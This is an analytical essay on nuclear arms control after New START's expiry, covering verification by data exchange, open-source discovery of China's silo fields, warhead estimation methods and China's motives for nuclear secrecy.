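Hours after the treaty expired, Trump posted that it had been "badly negotiated" and that American experts should work on a new one instead of extending it, DW (2026) reported. Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) treated the post as a rejection of Putin's offer, as did the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published in December. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, wrote in late November that Washington "never formally answered". These accounts are compatible, since Trump dismissed the offer in public but his government apparently never replied through diplomatic channels.

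In Abu Dhabi, American and Russian representatives also reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did, and according to Lewis this was still Russia's position in November.

Relations did not improve over the year. In July, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov complained that the United States had chosen an arms race when it declined to keep the limits voluntarily, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported. A source told another Russian newspaper, Kommersant (2026), in August that the two governments were holding no dialogue. In October, Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming arms control talks, according to the news agency RIA Novosti (2026). At a summit in November, the American,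 Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association reported in December that there were still no negotiations.

Even if both countries are keeping to the limits, neither can check the other's warheads as it once did. In Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis points out that Putin's offer covered the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or verification. He says American submarines could go to sea with more warheads on their missiles without the Russians knowing.

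An informal promise would probably not bring the inspectors back either. In late 2009, when START was about to expire, the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond the treaty's limits. According to Lewis, Moscow refused partly because foreign inspectors could be admitted only under a ratified treaty.

### Openness in exchange for openness

Each government shared its data in exchange for the other's, and they matched even small details of the exchange. They agreed to exchange flight-test data on equal numbers of missile launches, up to five a year. Each carried out 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, said in 2012 that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce its own about a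 day later. In 2023, the United States withheld data as a countermeasure after Russia stopped providing its own.

The totals of May 2023 are an exception, because the United States published them after Russia had stopped providing any. The State Department said it was doing so voluntarily, "in the interest of transparency", according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. publishes nuclear weapons numbers as Russia ignores treaty obligations*. In July 2024 the United States also released its stockpile total without getting anything in return. It has therefore sometimes been willing to release totals unilaterally, but it gave Russia the locations of its missiles and access to its bases only in exchange for the same, and withdrew both when Russia did.

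The two forces were also similar enough for a fair exchange of information. In March 2022 the United States declared 1,515 warheads and Russia 1,474, a difference of less than 3 per cent. Russia had fewer missiles and bombers, but both countries had hundreds, so neither revealed much more than it learned.

China was not a party to New START, so it owed the United States and Russia no data and had no right to theirs. When the treaty expired, China's disarmament ambassador said that the country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", Liang reported. New START therefore shows how the United States behaved when Russia traded data with it and when Russia stopped, but it offers no direct evidence of what China would disclose in a similar trade.

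## How China's silo fields were found and how its warheads are estimated

China never took part in a data exchange like New START's, so outsiders have had to work out the size of its forces. In the summer of 2021, three groups of researchers using commercial or free satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. The silos were fairly easy to count, but estimating the warheads that go with them is much harder, and the same silo count is consistent with totals that differ by hundreds of warheads.

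### Three fields in one summer

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, found the first field, near Yumen in Gansu province. Eveleth had worked with Jeffrey Lewis at the center on a catalogue of China's missile units. The Washington Post first reported the discovery on 30 June. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 construction sites across roughly 1,800 square kilometres, each about 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour.

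Large shelters covered the sites. Analysts knew this type of shelter from Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia, where earlier images had shown silo parts lying outside the shelters. At Yumen, a few images also showed a circular excavation before workers covered it. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected each of several partly buried buildings to ten of the sites, which suggested that the buildings were launch control centres.

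The images came from Planet, an American company whose small satellites photograph the area almost daily at a resolution of 3 metres. A silo shaft 6 metres wide is two pixels across in these images. The shelters that hid the silos made them easy to find, because a shelter of some 4,000 square metres fills more than 400 pixels. Sharper images cover only about 80 square kilometres each, and Lewis and Eveleth thought finding the field with those alone would have been impossible.

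They first dated the start of construction to after February 2021, but older images moved it back to March 2020. China had been building for about 15 months before the public heard of it.

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) spotted the second field, 380 kilometres north-west of the first, near Hami in Xinjiang. The New York Times reported it on 26 July. According to FAS's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, work there had begun only in March 2021. Domes covered 14 silos and workers had cleared ground for another 19, but the outline of the whole grid was already visible, so FAS could project a total of about 110 silos, which is also the present count.

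On 12 August the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, disclosed a third field near Hanggin Banner, in the Ordos area of Inner Mongolia. Lee, in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, used images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites and found at least 29 sites, 13 of them under domes. The evidence was weaker than at Yumen because the domes looked slightly different and no known missile unit was nearby. Lee relied on the spacing of the sites, the digging pattern and the general use of domes.

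China's Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles, usually deploys launchers in multiples of six or twelve, so Lee expected the Ordos field to have at least 30 to 36 silos. It now has 90. Lee's figure was only a minimum, but the difference shows how much the projection for Hami depended on that field's regular grid. The silos at Ordos are placed more irregularly, so the field's final size was hard to predict when it was only partly built.

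### Checking what was under the domes

By November 2021, workers had removed more than 40 of the shelters, at least 29 of them at Yumen, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. This exposed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds of earth. The mounds had small buildings beside them and access roads with wide turns that would suit missile trucks.

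Jilantai again provided the best evidence, because construction there was further along. Images of one site from August 2019 showed a deep shaft inside a wider, shallower hole. Workers put a shelter over it the next month and later removed the shelter. In the summer of 2021, a satellite photographed what appeared to be a crew loading a missile. Other images showed semicircular sections that builders may lower into the ground to form a silo's walls.

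The FAS analysts also considered innocent explanations. Domes can protect freshly poured concrete, which can crack in Jilantai's winters, when temperatures fall below −25°C. Some Chinese wind farms look like silo fields in coarse images, but their structures are much closer together and, in sharper images, visibly much smaller. FAS knew of no other dome complexes on this scale in China. It still called the silos "suspected" and warned against confirmation bias, because Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied what they were.

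The US military treated the fields as real. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reported that Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, spoke in August of a "strategic breakout" by China. His statement supports the independent researchers' findings because US officials can draw on intelligence that the researchers did not have.

In *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, Faust (2022) used the three fields to look for places where China might build a fourth. Faust measured the ground at all three and found it flat and either bare or covered in scrub. Faust then searched China for similar terrain that was within 81 kilometres of a railway and had bedrock more than 25 metres down, deep enough to dig a silo quickly. The search produced eight candidate areas. It left out much of the south-west, where the ground is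 otherwise suitable but there are few railways.

In their 2026 count, Kristensen and colleagues list only three silo fields, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Ordos, which they call Yulin, for a total of 320. China is also building about 30 silos for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile, in mountains further south and east. That makes 350 new silos, not counting about 15 for training at Jilantai.

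### How many of the silos hold missiles

The Pentagon's figure of more than 100 loaded silos is about a third of the 320. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that FAS regularly monitored the fields and had not found enough evidence to corroborate the figure. A later search by Kristensen and colleagues, using images from several satellite companies, found no widespread loading either. The Pentagon may still be right. Korda suggests that its figure could be based on human sources or intercepted signals, and commercial satellites can miss loading that happens between passes.

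Activity at a silo is also easy to misread. In April and May 2024, FAS saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but the covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath. FAS thinks the crews were repairing or replacing silo lids, since American intelligence had reported that corruption in the Rocket Force and its suppliers had left some lids unable to open properly.

Official and independent counts of the whole force also differ. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, including mobile launchers, and 400 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers and think China may have assigned missiles to just over 300 of them. If both Pentagon figures are right, at least 150 launchers are empty.

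China may intend to leave some silos empty. In 2021 Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that it was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would have to target all of them, while Eveleth was neutral. The United States had planned a similar "shell game" for its MX missile in the late 1970s, with 200 missiles moving among 4,600 shelters. At that ratio, 320 silos would hold only 14 missiles. The Pentagon's figure, if correct, rules out a ratio that extreme, but China could still leave half the silos empty. According to a 1992 article that Lewis and Eveleth cite, China protected its early DF-5s by digging shallow holes and disguising them as silos.

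### From silos to warheads

A country's supply of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads, limits how many warheads it can build. *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011) used this limit to argue against a Georgetown University study that suggested China might be hiding 3,000 warheads in tunnels. That many warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium, at 3 to 4 kilograms each. China had about 1.8 tonnes, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. It also had far less highly enriched uranium than it would need.

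The estimate of China's plutonium has since risen to about 2.9 tonnes, enough for roughly 725 to 970 warheads at the same 3 to 4 kilograms each. Kristensen and colleagues likewise think that existing material could support an increase to about 1,000 warheads. China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s, so most of the increase in the estimate since 2011 probably reflects better outside analysis rather than new production.

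Even this limit is therefore not firm, and Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint on the buildup than many assume. Another supposed limit, on tritium, has already proved wrong. In 2011 Kristensen thought China probably made only enough tritium to maintain about 300 warheads, half the number FAS now estimates it has.

China could also make more plutonium. It is building two fast-breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as they run, and satellite images suggest the first may be operating. By some estimates, the pair could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 to 110 warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make weapons material.

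The amount of fissile material a country has limits how many warheads it can build, but it is a poor guide to how many the country has built, because governments keep some material in reserve. Analysts therefore also count missiles, submarines and bombers, and estimate how many warheads China has made for each type. For example, they count the garages at mobile missile bases and infer the number of launchers from the standard size of a brigade. The estimate of about 28 mobile launchers for the DF-41, a newer intercontinental missile, comes from counting garages.

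The next step, assigning warheads to launchers, takes more judgement. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead about 4,000 kilometres. Kristensen and colleagues assign about 100 warheads to this force because they think most of the missiles have conventional missions. They check such judgements against official American statements, but note that officials rarely give evidence and may assume the worst case.

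The warhead estimate for the new silos depends heavily on which missile they hold. In 2021 Lewis and Eveleth expected the DF-41, which analysts now think can carry up to three warheads. The Pentagon has since identified the missiles as DF-31 variants, which Kristensen and colleagues assume carry one warhead each. A canister marked "DF-31BJ" in a September 2025 parade in Beijing supported that identification, because the J probably stands for *jing* ("well"), the Chinese military's word for a silo. The one-warhead assumption is still open to doubt, since the head of US Strategic Command suggested in 2023 that a version of the DF-31 could carry several.

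A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. Kristensen and colleagues assign up to 160 of their estimated 620 warheads to the new silos, leaving about 460 for the rest of the force. The total is then:

460 + 320 × (share of silos filled) × (warheads per missile)

| Share of new silos filled | One warhead per missile | Two warheads | Three warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | about 570 | about 670 | 780 |
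| Half | 620 | 780 | 940 |
| All | 780 | 1,100 | 1,420 |

The number of silos is the same in every cell, but the largest total is about two and a half times the smallest. The estimate of 620 corresponds to half the silos holding one warhead each. If China has filled only a third of them, as the Pentagon's figure implies, about 50 of those warheads are unaccounted for. Kristensen and colleagues suppose that China has already made warheads for missiles it is still fielding. That is plausible, but satellite images cannot confirm it, just as they could not show how many AI chips were inside a data centre.

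The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) assumed a much higher number, ten warheads per missile. It pointed out that 300 silos would then give China more warheads on these missiles than the United States had deployed on all its long-range forces. But ten is unlikely. Lewis and Eveleth noted that DF-41 tests had reportedly carried only two. A force of 3,000 warheads would also face the same plutonium shortage as the force in the Georgetown estimate. Even the totals of 1,100 and 1,420 in the table would probably require new fissile material.

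### How good the estimates have been

Outsiders can check their methods where a government later publishes the real number, and the United States has done so several times. FAS's estimates of the American stockpile came very close. Its estimates of retired warheads did not:

| Official count | FAS estimate | Official figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, September 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 1.3% too high |
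| Retired warheads, September 2020 | 1,750 | about 2,000 | about 12% too low |
| Stockpile, September 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 1.1% too low |
| Retired warheads, September 2023 | 1,336 | about 2,000 | about 33% too low |

The stockpile estimates are less impressive than they look because the stockpile hardly changed. Before the 2024 release, the latest official figure was 3,750 warheads. Repeating that figure would have given an error of two for September 2023, whereas FAS was off by 40. For 2020, repeating the previous official figure of 3,822 would have given an error of 72, slightly worse than FAS's 50.

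The 2010 release was a harder test, because no official figure later than 1961 had been public until then. In *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, Kristensen reported that his February 2009 estimate had been off by 87 warheads, less than 2 per cent. FAS later gave the error as 13 warheads, perhaps by comparing the official number with a newer estimate. Either result shows that careful outsiders can estimate a secret total well. But the United States had already disclosed a good deal about its missiles and bombers, including data under the START treaty.

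FAS's errors in estimating retired US warheads are a better guide to how far estimates for China could be off. In 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry said that about 2,500 were awaiting dismantlement. According to its 2021 analysis, FAS assumed that technicians were still dismantling around 300 a year, but the government had slowed the work. The estimate became less accurate because nobody outside the government could see the rate change. FAS corrected it using the official figure released in 2021, but it became less accurate again, and by 2024 the error was larger than before.

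Analysts have to make a similar assumption about how fast China builds warheads, and they have never had an official total to start from. The stockpile is also growing quickly, so last year's number is a poor guide to this year's. China stores nearly all its warheads away from the missiles, so even a perfect count of launchers would not show how many warheads it has.

Estimates have differed widely. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's operational warheads in the "low-200s", while FAS estimated a total of about 350 in mid-2021. Different definitions and a year of growth might explain some of the gap, but probably not all. The estimates are much closer now, with the Pentagon's in the "low 600s" and FAS's at 620, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right because FAS's figure relies on the Pentagon's.

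Kristensen and colleagues have more confidence in their estimate for China than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but less than in those for the United States, Russia, Britain and France. They don't publish a margin of error for China, but the table of silo assumptions suggests that it should be at least several tens of warheads in either direction.

### Forecasts of the Chinese arsenal

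American forecasts of China's arsenal were too high for decades. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have 592 warheads by 1989 and 818 by 1994. In 2011 Kristensen estimated that it still had about 240. The agency projected in 1999 that China might have more than 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. Kristensen also said that a decade of American projections for China's long-range missile warheads had forecast too many too soon.

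Not all such forecasts have been inflated. In 2011 Kristensen wrote that "no vast warhead expansion is in sight", relying partly on an American intelligence finding that China already had enough fissile material for its immediate needs. He was right for some years, but then China began the largest expansion in its history. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, predicted that China would "at least double" its stockpile over the next decade. Zhang estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, so the arsenal doubled in at most seven years.

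The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to Kristensen and colleagues, this projection appears simply to extend the growth from 2019 to 2023. The same method produced the Pentagon's 2022 forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which the Pentagon has not repeated since.

The Pentagon's published figures for China's stockpile rose by roughly 100 warheads a year, from over 400 in 2022 to over 600 in 2024, but the Pentagon then reported slower production. FAS's estimate went from about 600 in March 2025 to 620 in 2026. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add more than 75 warheads a year.

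China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Korda called the projection "increasingly plausible" in January 2026, and the new silos give China room for more missiles. But if China put a single-warhead missile in every new silo, it would have only about 780 warheads in total. The rest would have to come from missiles with several warheads, or from other forces such as new submarines and the additional DF-5s. A total between 750 and 1,000 in 2030 therefore seems at least as likely as one above 1,000. Forecasters are trying to predict decisions that Chinese leaders may not have made yet, and satellite images can't show those.

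### A limit that satellites could check

Since outsiders can count launchers much better than warheads, Lewis proposed in November 2026 that a first agreement with China should limit missiles and bombers, not warheads. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to keep no more than 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, as long as the other two did the same. The number comes from New START.

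Lewis published the idea two days after the three presidents' summit in Shenzhen. He thinks that verifying a warhead limit would require inspections beyond anything China has accepted. The two large arsenals are also unlikely to shrink to China's level. Delivery vehicles are closer in number, and all three countries are already below 700:

| Deployed weapons | United States, September 2022 | Russia, September 2022 | China, 2025 | China with all launchers loaded |
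|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 396 | 310 | 400 | 550 |
| Submarine missiles | 220 | about 160 | up to 72 | up to 72 |
| Heavy bombers | 43 | up to 70 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Total | 659 | 540 | about 492 | about 642 |

The American and Russian totals are the last the two governments exchanged, so they are four years old. Lewis took the figure for China's land-based missiles from the Pentagon and estimated its submarine missiles and bombers himself.

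The proposal asks China to declare very little. Each government would state which types of weapon the limit covers, and the others would count those weapons by satellite. China would not have to give a warhead total, the locations of its missiles or access to its bases, all of which the United States has provided either under New START or voluntarily.

Lewis admits that the treaty's rules fit China awkwardly, especially its empty silos. Only loaded silos would count towards the limit of 700, and without inspectors nobody could check which ones were loaded. The uncertainty is tolerable for now because China would be within the limit either way. Its total would be about 390 with the lower estimate by Kristensen and colleagues of just over 300 missiles, and 642 if every launcher were loaded. But the higher total would leave room for only 58 more, so one further silo field could start an argument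 over whether the silos were empty.

The H-6N bomber is another poor fit, because the parties would have to agree whether to treat it as a heavy bomber. China has about 20 of them, each able to carry a ballistic missile that may be nuclear. Counting them would not change whether China is under 700 today, but it would matter more if China's missile force kept growing.

The plan's most serious weakness is that it does not limit warheads. If China filled all 320 new silos and later replaced single-warhead missiles with ones carrying three, it would add 640 warheads without changing its count under the plan. The United States could likewise put more warheads on its existing missiles. Lewis concedes that the limit would not stop China from moving towards parity. He presents it as a way to allow time for talks before the three countries commit to expanding their forces, which is hard to reverse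 once governments have planned and paid for it.

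## What China discloses about its nuclear forces and why it withholds the rest

Outsiders have to estimate the size of China's arsenal because the Chinese government publishes almost no numbers. It does explain its nuclear policy at length, parade its missiles and announce some tests in advance. In other fields, such as the chemical industry, it files detailed declarations and admits foreign inspectors. China may withhold nuclear numbers to protect a small force, to keep something back for negotiations, to hide an attempt to match the United States, or out of habit. Its behavior as the arsenal grows would depend on which of these motives it has.

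### Policy without numbers

The fullest recent statement of Chinese policy is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office and China's first on arms control in 20 years. In it the government repeats its old commitments never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security". It gives no warhead total or missile count and does not define the minimum, which could mean 200 warheads or 2,000.

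The Chinese government lists the abilities it is improving, including early warning, rapid response, getting missiles past defences and surviving an attack. It calls the resulting force "lean and effective". *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that this phrase is traditional, which suggests that policy has stayed the same while the arsenal has grown. According to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, Beijing neither acknowledged the buildup nor explained it. It came closest when it blamed American missile defences and nuclear forces, though it referred to the United States only as "a certain country".

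In the white paper, the Chinese government also defends the lack of numbers. It argues that transparency should be voluntary and should suit each country's security situation. It says openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, so it presents its promise not to use nuclear weapons first as a disclosure in its own right.

China's promise of no first use is less useful to foreign governments than a warhead count would be. They could at least compare a count with outside estimates, but they can compare the promise only with China's military preparations, most of which are secret.

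### Parades, broadcasts and test notices

China reveals more about the types of nuclear weapon it has than about how many. It first paraded its strategic missiles in 1984, when it showed nine missiles of three types, according to the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily (2026). At the parade of September 2025, the Rocket Force showed 24 missiles of six types. China Daily's *PLA reveals nuclear deterrence system* lists six weapons in the parade that the military had kept classified until then. One was the DF-31BJ, whose marked canister helped outsiders identify the missile in the new silos. China also publicly showed an air-launched nuclear weapon for the first time. The parade did not reveal how many more missiles China has in storage or in silos.

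State television has become more open too. In August 2025 it broadcast footage of an intercontinental missile test from September 2024. *Classified military operations disclosed* (Zhao Lei, 2025) described the footage as the first public video of the launch. State television has also given specifications for the DF-5, a missile from the 1970s. According to Asia Times, the broadcast put the yield of its single warhead at 3 to 4 megatons, about 200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates 4.5 megatons for the DF-5A, so the broadcast added a little to what outsiders knew about an old weapon.

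China notified "relevant countries" before it test-fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It gave notice again before a submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific on 6 July 2026, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026). China Daily's *China successfully tests nuclear-capable missile* (2026) called the 2026 flight the longest yet by a Chinese naval missile. A Defence Ministry spokesperson said the notice showed the "openness and transparency" of the armed forces, according to ECNS's *Nuclear submarine missile test a routine military training* (2026).

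These notices reduce the risk that another country mistakes a test for an attack, but they are mostly voluntary. The only notification agreement mentioned in the white paper is with Russia. The United States has no comparable agreement with China, so it cannot assume China will announce every launch.

### Five years of near silence about the silos

When researchers found the silo fields in 2021, Beijing neither confirmed nor denied what they were. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, denied that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear forces. The November 2025 white paper did not mention the silos.

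The first acknowledgement came in a state television documentary in July 2026. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes an interview with Cui Daohu, an officer in a Rocket Force engineering unit. Cui said that each position his unit completed let China deploy more strategic weapons and have them ready sooner. He called the installations "strategic trump cards" and said they could withstand an attack and support a counterattack.

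It isn't certain which silos Cui meant. He did not name the missile, and RT thought his description fit the DF-5, whose new silos are in the mountains. In September, two Croatian-language newspapers instead linked the disclosure to the desert fields. Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026) reported that nobody directly connected with the Chinese state had spoken publicly about the project since 2021. Večernji list's *FOTO Kina godinama šutjela o ovome, sada je prvi put progovorila* more cautiously reported that China had "almost openly" acknowledged the fields.

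Chinese state television broadcast an interview in which an engineer praised his unit's work. He said nothing that foreign governments could use to correct their estimates, so the interview fell well short of a declaration. But state television would be very unlikely to have aired it without approval, so someone in authority had presumably decided that the subject was no longer taboo.

### Talks with Washington and Moscow

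American and Chinese officials last held a meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In July 2024 China announced that it had suspended discussions about holding another. China's stated reason, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), was American arms transfers to Taiwan. Officials from the two countries still met quietly in 2026, on the margins of multilateral meetings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

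At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

China has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join arms control talks. The white paper repeated this condition in 2025, but Xi left it out of his statement at the summit, where he said only that nuclear weapons should be banned and destroyed "over time". China may be becoming more flexible, or Xi may have wanted to avoid an argument with the other two presidents while he was hosting them.

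Trump's remarks to Fox News that morning suggest that China still makes the demand in private. He said that when the United States asks China to stop building, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons. That would cut the American stockpile from about 3,700 warheads to 1,700, still nearly three times the estimate for China. If Trump's account is accurate, China has specified how many weapons it wants the United States to give up, though it has never published the size of its own arsenal.

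### What China does declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare certain industrial plants and admit international inspectors. According to the white paper, China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member. By the end of 2024 inspectors had made 701 visits, 508 of them to civilian plants. Many of the other 193 were presumably to places where Japanese forces abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War.

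The Chinese state can therefore collect data from companies, hand it to an international body on schedule and let foreign inspectors check it. The declarations are also fairly safe to make because China has renounced chemical weapons. An inspector at a chemical plant might learn a commercial secret but should not find anything that weakens China's defences.

China's nuclear declarations are much narrower. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to open all their nuclear sites. China has a voluntary agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, which excludes weapons plants, and the agency chooses some of them to inspect.

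China also publishes no official figures for its uranium enrichment capacity. Enrichment makes fuel for reactors and, at higher levels, material for warheads. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, Zhang (2026) estimated each plant's capacity from satellite images, Chinese publications and conversations with Chinese experts. Zhang found that capacity has roughly doubled since 2020, probably for weapons as well as nuclear power, and considers a plant at Emeishan the most likely source of any new uranium for warheads.

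China has sent the United Nations a report on its military spending every year since 2007. Like the American stockpile total, these reports are voluntary, and no inspectors check them.

China used to report its civilian plutonium. In 1997 it and eight other countries agreed to send the IAEA yearly statements for publication. Its last known statement listed about 41 kilograms of separated plutonium at the end of 2016, enough for 10 to 13 warheads. China began building the first of two new fast-breeder reactors at the end of 2017. By some estimates, the pair could eventually produce eight times the declared amount in weapon-grade plutonium each year.

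Beijing has not publicly explained why the statements stopped. The timing suggests that it was willing to report its plutonium while it had little, and became less willing as the amounts were about to become significant. The agreement was not legally binding, so China broke no legal obligation by stopping. China has continued to make its chemical declarations, which a treaty requires. The two cases differ in legal force and military sensitivity, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more to Beijing.

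### Protecting a small force

One reason for China to hide the size of its arsenal is fear of a first strike. According to a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2021), China has worried for decades that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could stop it from retaliating. An attack might destroy most of its missiles on the ground, and the defences might then stop the few that China launched.

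Zhang argues that this fear is the main cause of the buildup. In this account, China has always sized its force against its main adversary. By the 1980s it could strike back at Soviet cities, which its leaders judged sufficient, so they stopped building and stopped producing fissile material. The force could do almost nothing against the United States, but relations with Washington were then close enough that this hardly mattered. That changed after 2011, when Beijing began to treat Washington as its chief opponent. Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 then set the scale of the new force.

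This explains why China is building up its forces, but not why it hides them. Rust argues that greater openness from China would not necessarily be a good sign, because it could mean China is moving away from a defensive posture. A country that plans only to retaliate needs some of its weapons to survive a first strike, and they are more likely to survive if the attacker doesn't know where they are.

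Hiding which silos hold missiles can greatly increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. Suppose 100 of China's 320 new silos are loaded, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets in case one fails or misses. The attacker needs 200 warheads if it knows which silos are loaded, but 640 if it doesn't and has to target them all.

| Silos loaded | Warheads needed if the attacker knows which | Warheads needed if it does not | Extra warheads |
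|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 640 | 440 |
| 200 | 400 | 640 | 240 |
| 320 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

The United States has about 1,370 warheads deployed on missiles. An attack with 200 of them would use about 15 per cent, while one with 640 would use nearly half and leave far fewer to deter Russia. Because China leaves some silos empty, 200 warheads fired at 100 silos chosen at random would hit only about 31 of the loaded ones on average and leave 69 missiles untouched.

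China protects its silo-based missiles by hiding which silos are loaded. If it announced that exactly 100 of its 320 silos held missiles, an attacker would still have to target all 320. A stockpile total would help an attacker even less, because a figure such as 620 warheads doesn't show how many are in silos, on trucks or in storage. The United States makes the same distinction by publishing its total but keeping its deployments secret.

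Defenders of China's secrecy could reply that even a total helps an attacker estimate the retaliation it would face. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of China's 320 silos, and each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, a silo would have a 4 per cent chance of surviving. If China could not launch before the warheads arrived, about four missiles would survive if 100 silos were loaded, and about 13 if all were. A government that trusted its defences to stop five missiles might risk an attack in the first case but not the second. China would then be safer if the attacker could not rule out that all 320 silos were loaded.

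Publishing a total can also help an enemy's intelligence services. If they had identified 60 loaded silos, they would learn from an official figure of 100 that they had 40 left to find.

Fear of a first strike gives China some reason to withhold a count of loaded silos, but much less reason to withhold its stockpile total. The Pentagon already publishes its own estimates of both, and American planners would probably trust those more than an announcement from Beijing. Britain and France have smaller arsenals than China, yet both released more information about them after 2010. They could do so fairly safely because they rely mainly on submarines, which are hard to find whether or not the total is public. China keeps most of its force on land, so it has more to fear from disclosure than they do, but that fear is a good reason to hide the weapons' locations and still a rather weak one to hide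 the total.

### Bargaining from a weaker position

China may also be withholding its numbers so that it can trade them for concessions. Washington has asked for more openness for years. If China published a total without getting anything in return, it could no longer trade the figure for American cuts, limits on missile defence or a promise of no first use. Washington would also have a baseline for demanding a freeze while the United States still had about six times as many warheads.

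China's official position fits this reasoning. The government writes that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and that others should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Rust adds that Beijing has seen most measures to reduce nuclear risk as harmful to its ability to strike back. On that view, an equal exchange of information with the United States would disadvantage China, because its weaker force would lose more protection than the US force would.

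China also uses nuclear arms control talks as leverage on other issues. It suspended them in 2024 over Taiwan. The United States and Russia, by contrast, kept exchanging New START data for a year after Russia invaded Ukraine.

If China were keeping its warhead total secret to use in a bargain, we would expect it to say at some point what it wanted in return, and it has not done so publicly. According to Trump, China demanded that the United States have 2,000 fewer weapons, but this was in exchange for halting its buildup rather than for disclosing its total. China may have made an offer in private, or it may be waiting for a stronger position, since the American stockpile was about 13 times as large as its own in 2019.

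### Secrecy as a habit of the political system

Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on Chinese politics. In *The Bomb is Back* (2026), he describes secrecy so routine that it misleads China's own officials. Beijing excludes many of its nuclear experts from internal discussions of strategy, and even senior officials outside Xi's inner circle are poorly informed.

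Zhao's main example is Fu Cong, who later denied the dramatic expansion. At a 2019 conference, Fu said that launching missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land, would be incompatible with no first use. The military was already pursuing that ability, and Zhao concludes that Fu apparently did not know. Fu may have known and chosen to mislead his audience. But Zhao's conclusion is consistent with his own conversations, in which he found that senior diplomats were often unaware of authoritative military documents that consider threatening nuclear use to deter conventional attacks on strategic targets.

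If Zhao is right, foreign governments should be wary of even sincere reassurances from Chinese diplomats. When Fu issued his denial in 2022, he may not have been told how many silos the Rocket Force was building.

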